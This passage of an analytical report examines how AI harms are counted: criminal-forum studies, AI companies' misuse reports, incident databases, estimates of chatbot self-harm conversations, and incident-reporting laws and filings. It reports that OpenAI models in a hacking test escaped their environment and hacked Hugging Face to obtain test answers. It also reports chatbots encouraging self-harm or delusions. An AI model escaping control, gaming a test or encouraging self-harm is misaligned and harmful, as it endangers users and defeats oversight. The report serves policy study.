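| Obtaining stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Sharing techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forging identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out the fraud | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the money | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The last two stages have only eight of the 1,102 AI-related posts and comments, partly because these communities are small. If their members had mentioned AI as often as people in the three middle stages did, there would have been about 25 mentions. Eight is well below 25, but that gap is much less striking than the one between eight and 1,102.

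The stages are also rougher than their names imply, because Sundriyal and colleagues assigned whole communities to a stage, not individual posts. The stage "carrying out the fraud" consists of a single community about banks, and someone who described a successful AI-assisted scam in the general fraud community would count under "sharing techniques". Their list of expressions doesn't include "AI" by itself, so they would miss a user who wrote only that AI had made a fake passport photograph. A joke about ChatGPT, however, counts as AI-related.

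Sundriyal and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the low numbers. People in the later stages may have little use for AI, may be adopting it late, or may not discuss their work in semi-public places. The first AI-related post or comment in the bank community came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came after 27 months. These delays are consistent with late adoption, but there were so few mentions that a single user could have changed either date.

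### What the forums miss

Anyone can join the forums in the Cambridge archive. Professional gangs and government hackers have little reason to explain their methods there, and many criminals have moved to private chats, Discord or Telegram. For example, Hughes and colleagues saw almost no first-hand discussion of using deepfakes in commercial fraud, and suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud.

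People who post on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet about AI. Sellers of criminal chatbots may exaggerate to attract customers. Skilled hackers may not want to hurt their reputation by admitting that a beginner with a chatbot could do their job. Anyone who has found a profitable use for AI has reason to hide it from competitors.

Hughes and colleagues answer that important advances don't stay secret on these forums. If AI were transforming hacking, they would expect people to be selling tools, guides and services based on it, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is good for specialised tools but weaker for AI, because criminals can buy most of what they need from a mainstream company for a monthly fee. The researchers themselves noticed that when forum users asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the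 AI companies' own agents. Criminals might therefore use AI heavily but trade very few AI tools.

The forum research seems to contradict Anthropic's on whether AI helps unskilled attackers. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, and concluded that the attackers who benefit most aren't necessarily the most skilled. But their score depends largely on what people asked for and what Claude could contribute. It barely measures whether the resulting tools worked, and beginners on the forums were complaining that theirs didn't. A novice who spent a month building malware that never ran could get a medium risk score from Anthropic and also write one of those complaints. Anthropic also left out accounts with too little activity to classify, which probably included many novices who gave up quickly.

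The Dread study and Anthropic's both found that AI is less common in the later stages of a crime. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because those stages are the hardest to observe with either study's data. Criminals can carry them out without asking Claude for help or posting about them on a forum.

### Why AI companies might publish a lot or a little

AI companies choose what to publish about misuse, and they don't count the same things. Anthropic's study counts accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report counts the networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, more than 40 in total. A November 2025 analysis by Google's threat intelligence group describes particular malicious programs, including some that query a language model while they run. A network may have one account or hundreds, so these figures don't show which company has the most misuse.

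Publishing a lot about misuse can benefit a company by showing that its staff are looking for criminals and by warning potential victims and other companies. It can also be advertising, since government hackers' interest in a model implies that the model is capable. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's new safeguards and its programme for legitimate security workers alongside the misuse, and mention a stronger model that approaches the most skilled humans at finding software flaws.

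Hughes and colleagues argue that alarm about AI attracts investment by making the technology seem more powerful, and encourages regulation that only large companies can comply with. They are just as wary of the security industry, which they say has "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon". Verizon sells security services, and so did one of the partners behind the ransomware paper.

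AI companies also have good reasons to publish little. Disclosing misuse is embarrassing because every case is evidence that the safeguards failed, at least for a while. In the espionage campaign, for example, attackers broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries with Claude's help. Details of how staff caught one criminal can help others avoid detection, and the police may want a case kept quiet. A company that searches hard for misuse and publishes everything it finds can also look worse than a competitor that hardly searches, as happens with reports of child-abuse material.

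Publishing a few dramatic cases without the totals satisfies most of these motives. A company can show that it is vigilant and its product is powerful without revealing how often its safeguards fail. Anthropic's study goes well beyond that, with hundreds of accounts and a published scoring method. But Guru and colleagues don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, how many it examined, or how many of the 832 users went on to harm anyone.

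## Chatbots and self-harm: a handful of news reports and millions of conversations

A chatbot company can read its users' conversations but rarely learns what happened to the users afterwards. Journalists learn what happened to a few of them, often because a family has sued. Mengesha and colleagues used both kinds of evidence to study conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. For 2025, they found three individual cases in one public incident database and six in another. Using statistics from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, they estimated that a chatbot responded badly in 4 million conversations.

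### How a case gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Volunteers send in articles, mostly from the news, and human editors decide which ones describe a distinct incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

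A single editor can also change the mix of cases in a database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 109 entries added from February to April 2026, when Atherton was searching news sources in south-eastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. The new entries include several fake medical advertisements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. Nine of the entries belong to a broad category for chatbots and self-harm, which covers both a man's death in Colorado and a Chinese chatbot that insulted someone who wanted help with computer code. The totals for past years keep changing because editors keep adding old cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out.

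Software does nearly all the work of compiling the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles from around the world into clusters, each about one event. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm), and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and each cluster gets the most common label.

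The OECD warns that articles published after AIM's four-day window are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", although the software also compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones. This is a particular problem for deaths linked to chatbots, because news about them comes out in stages. In one well-known case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of talking with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personas. Newspapers covered his death in 2024, and in January 2026 they reported that the company had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

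The more general entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) include *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Content Exploits Over 1.2 Million Children* (2026), which covers victims around the world, and *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), which is based on a year-end article. In early December 2026, AIM's front page listed a fall in the price of Bitcoin as a hazard twice, because investors feared that AI might break its encryption. It also listed an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff had stopped the payment and the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

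A third database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), includes public disputes as well as harms. Its entries usually give only the year of an event, so they are of little use for tracking changes from month to month.

### Searching for cases from 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues began with conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many of these conversations each year involved a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. They then searched AIM and the AIID for matching entries.

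| Database | What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM | Individual cases, without repeats and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| AIID | Matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID | Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| AIID | Harms, as a language model estimated them | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |

The number of matching entries in AIM rose from 8 to 77, but the number of cases rose only from one to three. Most of the 77 entries were repeats, reports of lawsuits, or general articles about how chatbots respond to people in distress. The OECD also introduced its current sorting method in November 2024, near the end of the first year, and has been relabelling older entries since. Some of the rise in entries may come from that change.

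AIM holds six times as many incidents as the AIID but yielded only half as many cases for 2025. The search method may partly explain this. AIM doesn't allow bulk downloads, so Mengesha and colleagues filtered it by country, type of AI and type of harm. A language model assigns those labels, and the search would have missed any mislabeled entries.

Of the AIID's 12 entries for 2025, six are individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three more are safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give bad answers. The last three are a warning about Character.AI from the American Psychological Association, a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

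Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each entry represented. The review of personas and the OpenAI statement account for almost all of the estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Judging by the digits, the model probably guessed 10,000 to 110,000 for those two entries combined and 14 to 25 for the other ten combined.

There is little reason to trust that guess. By default, the model received only an entry's title, its short description and the names of those involved. Mengesha and colleagues found that the model agreed with human raters on which entries matched about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but they report no such check of the harm counts. OpenAI's statement gave a figure of more than a million people a week, far above even 110,000, and that figure covered users at risk rather than users whom a chatbot had harmed.

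Only the six individual cases, not the 10,014, could count towards a minimum. Mengesha and colleagues call these database figures "individually unrepresentative". Even the count of six may be out of date, because the copy of the AIID that they searched had 1,405 incidents. It probably didn't include Incident 1431, about a Florida man who died in October 2025 after Google's Gemini had reportedly reinforced his delusions.

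### From 0.15% of users to 12 million conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this amounts to over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025).

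Mengesha and colleagues used this percentage to estimate yearly totals for the United States. They took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's users who live there, and scaled that number up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other chatbots. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75, or about 34 million weekly users. By December 2025 the figure was 243 million. They then assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. Their total for 2024 corresponds to an average of about 51 million weekly users:

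51 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

For 2025 the average was about 154 million users, which gives 12 million conversations.

Finally, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often the chatbot gave an undesired response, meaning one that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed a rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5. The split of 2025 in the table assumes that the number of users grew steadily through the year.

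| Period | Relevant conversations | Undesired response | Conversations with an undesired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

The rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33, but the total rose from 2.4 million to 4 million because the number of conversations tripled. A parent who wants to know whether chatbots have become safer would look at the rate, while someone planning a crisis service would care more about the total.

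The yearly total also doesn't show how sharply the number fell during 2025. On the same assumptions, there were more than 600,000 conversations with an undesired response in July 2025 but only about 130,000 in December. That is roughly the number for January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many US users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year. About four-fifths of their total for 2025 comes from the months before GPT-5.

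### Testing the assumptions

The rates of undesired responses are the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong, and says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Applying those rates to every conversation probably overstates the number of undesired responses. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

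An error of the same size in both years would leave the trend intact, but the drop from 60% to 8% may itself be too large. That is a fall of 87%, whereas mental health experts who compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer model. If 8% is right for the updated GPT-5, GPT-4o's rate would have been about 17%. With the 20% for August and September unchanged, the totals would then be 0.7 million for 2024 and 1.7 million for 2025, and the yearly rate would have fallen only from 17% to 14%. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, which seems high for a trend that depends so much on the choice of test.

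OpenAI also grades its own models, and its results vary with the test. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 failed 23% of one set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the same model failed 13% of a test about self-harm intent and 20% of one about requests for instructions. Language models graded the addendum's tests. Human grading isn't definitive either, since experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A response counts as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the guidelines, so the same total might include both a kind reply that leaves out a helpline and a reply that encourages self-harm.

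The 0.15% is uncertain too. OpenAI acknowledges that its software raises some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%. OpenAI probably also missed some people, because the figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, and many people in distress express themselves indirectly. OpenAI made the estimate in autumn 2025, and nobody knows whether the same percentage applied in early 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots.

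Applying OpenAI's figures to the whole industry adds another uncertainty, which grew as the company's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. Character.AI is much smaller, with 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users. Most of the high-profile deaths involve teenagers, so an average over all users could miss the group at greatest risk.

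The estimate of 243 million weekly users is also suspiciously close to the 249 million US adults who are online. It must count many people twice because they use more than one chatbot.

Finally, OpenAI's figure is the share of users who have at least one such conversation in a week, so the estimate doesn't count individual conversations. Someone who has five in one week counts once, and someone who has one a week for ten weeks counts ten times. The 12 million for 2025 could therefore mean 12 million people who were each in distress for one week, or about 230,000 people who were in distress all year. Those two groups would need very different kinds of help.

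### An undesired response is not an injury

Most of the six AIID cases involve a person who died or was hurt, while the 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot gave a poor answer. The ratio between them, about one to 670,000, therefore doesn't measure how many cases the AIID misses. Many of the users in those conversations may have ignored the answer or talked to a friend the next day. If one undesired response in 100,000 led to an injury, 40 people would have been injured, and if one in 1,000 did, the number would be 4,000. We can't tell from OpenAI's figures or the databases which rate is closer.

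Starting from deaths is no easier. A death certificate doesn't record what someone typed into a chatbot, so a case may become known only if relatives find the conversations and talk to a lawyer or a reporter. So many people now use chatbots that many who die by suicide will have used one, whether or not it affected them. Chatbots may also have helped some users through a crisis, and Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis would subtract any harm chatbots prevented.

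Grading responses one at a time can also miss real harm. Discussing the 14-year-old's death, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. OpenAI says its latest models in October 2025 stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but it again designed the test itself. In a later post, OpenAI calls recognising "risk that only becomes clear over time" a difficult, long-term challenge.

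### What OpenAI published and what it left out

AI companies have good legal reasons to avoid counting injuries. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that keeps written records of the harm its AI has done may have to hand them over when someone sues. McGregor founded the AIID and had hoped companies would share their incidents with it, but after eight years few do. Many instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without being labeled as harm.

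OpenAI's disclosure fits this pattern. It gives the share of users who seem to be in distress and the share of test answers that fall short, but not what happened to any of the users. The company released these figures while announcing that it had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%, so it presented the large number of users in distress alongside evidence of progress.

OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in real conversations about self-harm and suicide had fallen by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after. With that rate, Mengesha and colleagues could have avoided their most doubtful assumption. Anyone, including a plaintiff's lawyer, could also have used it to work out roughly how many bad responses ChatGPT gives each week. OpenAI may have had scientific reasons for leaving it out, since it warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve. But it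 did publish the 0.15% figure, which is just as hard to measure.

### What news reports miss

Emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely makes the news. One exception, an AIID entry from early 2026, concerns a user who spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT "boyfriend" and felt intense grief whenever it lost track of their earlier conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users, again more than a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though this isn't always harmful.

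News coverage also shifts between topics. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, health and cyberattacks, and finds that some have taken up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others have declined. A theme's share can fall because that kind of harm has become less common or because reporters have become more interested in something else.

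Comparing incidents with all AI news has a similar limit. In January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. By December, according to AIM's front page, that share had fallen. Using the share is a sensible way to allow for growth in AI news, but it reveals little about the risk to each user, because AI news and AI use can grow at very different speeds.

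Research that uses these databases has the same gaps. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026), 1,143 came from AIM. Psychological harm is one of the most common types in the study, so news reports do capture some of it. But the study gives each incident only one code for the harm to the child, and it codes the 14-year-old's death as loss of life, so the totals for psychological harm leave out the months of dependence before it. For another 112 incidents, the reports didn't contain enough detail to assign any harm to an individual child.

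News reports cover some victims whom a chatbot company's statistics would leave out. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The girls had never used the app, so no count of its users or their conversations would have included them.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports can't measure harms that are very widespread, such as sexual deepfakes, or very private, such as conversations about self-harm. They recommend population surveys and data from AI companies instead. Some surveys already exist, including one from spring 2025 that found 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Surveys could also cover what the chatbot said and whether it helped, though they would miss anyone who had died and many of the most unwell people.

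## What AI incident laws let regulators see

OpenAI chose which figures about suicidal users to publish. Incident-reporting laws give companies less choice about what to disclose. But the AI laws in force in December 2026 apply to few developers and mostly cover disasters, and no authority appears to have published how many reports it has received. American rules on self-driving cars cover ordinary crashes and have produced far better data.

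### Who has to report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report "serious incidents". Article 55 covers companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, summarises serious incidents as events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment.

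California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to "frontier developers", the few companies that train the largest models. Illinois passed a third such law in 2026. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way, as Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
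| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authority in the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
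| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a public safety agency, if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |

Only Article 55 and SB 53 might be producing reports so far. Article 73 depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers postponed in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, 16 months later than planned, and August 2028 for the rest. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment brought the act into line with California's law. Wei and Heim note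 that China also had a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

The public will see little of what companies report. Under the EU's rules, reports go to several different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no authority has to combine or publish them. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the state's emergency office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

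If that summary lists no incidents, it will be hard to tell whether nothing happened, nothing that happened met the definition, or companies didn't report what they should have. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### The hack that California's law didn't cover

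In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment with safety filters turned off. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

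California's emergency office concluded that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury at the low end to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, at the high end. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the hack clearly met all of these conditions, especially the last.

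They also see the reporting requirement as circular, because a company has to supply details of an incident only if the model had been deceptive or had become more dangerous, and regulators would need those details to judge whether it had. Even when a report is required, it needs little more than a date and a short summary.

The EU's definition is broader. OpenAI told the AI Office about the hack, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") that OpenAI filed no formal report on the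 RubyGems incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office still knew about it and was in contact with the company.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission would not have needed to ask for the number if it had trusted its file of reports to be complete.

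### Everyday harms outside the definitions

The retired teacher who paid bail for her supposed grandson would appear in none of these reports. The voice-cloning company isn't a frontier developer, and its product isn't on the EU's high-risk list. Even if the gang had written its script with a frontier developer's chatbot, her $9,000 loss would be far below the American damage threshold of $1 billion. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $893 million, which is also less than that amount.

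Most deepfake abuse is missing for similar reasons. The students in Almendralejo used an app that made fake nude images of their classmates, and none of the four provisions requires a small company that offers such an app to report. The EU's 2026 amendments expand restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child-abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes, but banning a product doesn't show regulators how many people it has harmed.

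A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count in California either, because the law covers deaths only in narrow circumstances, such as after someone has stolen a model. In the EU, a death that AI indirectly led to can be a serious incident. A company that provides one of the most capable models might therefore have to report the suicide, but Article 55 places no duty on a smaller company that builds companion characters with someone else's model.

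Article 73 should eventually cover some harms that news reports tend to miss. Software that helps decide who receives public benefits is on the high-risk list, so a case like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could become reportable. But someone has to notice the pattern first. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider if it suspects a risk, and the provider's reporting deadline depends on finding at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm. If a family is wrongly accused of fraud, both the organisation and the provider may see only a single clerical error.

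The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of "potentially harmful patterns" as one purpose of the reporting duty. But according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the draft assumes that each incident involves a single system and a single event. It would work better for a medical device that injures a patient than for a scoring system that slightly disadvantages thousands of people, or for several systems that cause harm only in combination.

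### Why self-driving crash reports work better

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, has required makers and operators of self-driving cars to report certain crashes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had a specified result, such as an airbag going off, a car needing a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, or someone going to hospital.

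These reports are the source of the finding that crashes nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025 while the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

This calculation is possible partly because the event is clearly defined. It is easy to establish whether a car needed a tow, and the 30-second rule determines whether a crash counts without anyone having to decide if the software was to blame. The disadvantage is that the total includes crashes in which a careless human drove into a robotaxi. The operator is also easy to identify. It usually owns the car, knows whether the software was driving, and would find it hard to hide a crash from the other driver. It is also legally required to report the crash.

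The same federal order covers driver-assistance features in private cars, where these conditions are weaker. The manufacturer doesn't operate the cars and may never learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains.

Mileage is the weakest part even for robotaxis, because the crash reports don't include it. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Waymo had driven a cumulative total of about 170 million miles by December, and scaled this up using Waymo's share of the industry. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. But the share of crash reports is a good proxy for the share of miles only if Waymo crashes about as often per mile as its competitors, and safety researchers don't know whether it does.

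The crash rate fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 whichever share is used. A 68% share would mean about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million in 2025, while a 49% share would mean 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million. A rule requiring operators to report their mileage along with their crashes would remove most of the doubt about the rate.

A similar rule for chatbots would only partly work. The company is easy to identify, and it can count conversations. But the harm usually happens where the company can't see it, without a detectable event like an airbag going off.

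### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must describe their important risks in public filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In their November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings warn of the harms that the companies' AI systems later cause. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and had language models sort both the AI incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. A human coder largely agreed with the main model on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

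They then took the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, and checked whether a company involved had mentioned that type of risk.

| When the filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not mentioned in either filing. The share was 33% for system failures, 42% for fraud and manipulation, and 98% for harms to society such as disinformation. Alphabet, for instance, had disclosed the type of risk that arose when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type that arose when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

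The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but regulators may still not learn about most incidents, because a filing counts as a match if it mentions the right type of risk. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved. Similarly, after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed to them, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

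The 50% figure also depends on how finely the risks are sorted. The undisclosed share would be 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and 26% if a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure.

Most of the study's cases come from the news, so it has the usual gaps of incident databases. It also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents in the full collection, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because a single injury makes no difference to investors in a company that large.

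### Lawsuits, investigations and whistleblowers

Authorities can also look for harm themselves. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

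The states don't need an incident-reporting law to demand internal records in a lawsuit. Those records might include the rate of bad responses in real conversations, which OpenAI left out of its 2025 figures. But lawsuits take years, and a settlement can keep the records private. The cases that reach court also tend to have an identifiable victim and a surviving chat log, so they are no more representative of AI-enabled harm than news reports are.

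California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face hack. The most detailed public account came from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to which OpenAI gave access voluntarily. Mission Local reports that the groups could examine only 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated the problem.

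Illinois gives outsiders and staff a bigger role. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers there must have independent audits and an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees can also use the attorney general's hotline. If an auditor could compare a company's internal log with the reports it had sent to the state, the state would have some idea of how many incidents it was missing. California and New York also accept incident reports from the public, but few people outside a company could tell whether an event met the legal definition of an incident.

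### The case for wider reporting, and the costs

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments need to hear about problems before anyone gets hurt, because companies know far more about their models than governments do. Developers also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena would therefore require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when no harm followed.

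Disclosure may also reduce harm directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This supports publishing the reports, because customers and investors can't pressure a company over reports they can't see.

Companies reasonably object that each new law can bring its own form, definition and deadline. CCIA, a technology industry association, complained about the gap between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one. California's SB 53 partly addresses this concern by letting the state recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict, which a developer could then follow instead.

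Legal exposure is harder to deal with. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns its clients that a company that fails to report in the EU can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that users may also bring civil claims. Although the fines encourage companies to report the incidents they know about, the risk of civil claims discourages them from looking for others. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this may not reassure a company if a plaintiff's lawyer can use its report to work out where to look for evidence. A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage testing. If companies have to report only what their risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, they gain by doing fewer of them.

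Broad reporting duties can also flood the receiving agency with useless reports, as Amazon's million false positives did to the child-abuse tipline. California's emergency office defends the narrow scope of SB 53 partly for this reason. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena think better design can reduce most of these drawbacks. A company could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards, and report less urgent events at regular intervals. It could also combine and anonymise some reports. Regulators would have the power to change the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered.

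Regular totals would suit frequent harms especially well. If OpenAI and its competitors had sent a separate report for every undesired response about self-harm, they would have sent about 4 million reports from the United States for 2025, based on Mengesha and colleagues' estimates. A quarterly table giving the number of relevant conversations, the size of a random sample of them and the share of undesired responses in that sample would take less work to produce and be much more useful.

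Aviation offers a model for reporting events that companies or their staff would rather hide. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents still have to be reported separately. An AI engineer could use a similar system to report an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage.

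Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, however. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unreleased model might identify its developer. Confidential reports are also a poor way to measure how often something happens. NASA cautions against using its voluntary reports for that purpose, because a rise in reports could mean more incidents or just more trust in the people who receive the reports.

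## How far blind spots and incentives explain the differences

An institution can miscount harm because it has no way of seeing some cases, which is a blind spot, or because it has an incentive to count more or fewer. A new form or a better scanner may fix a blind spot, but an incentive may persist until someone changes who pays or who has to report.

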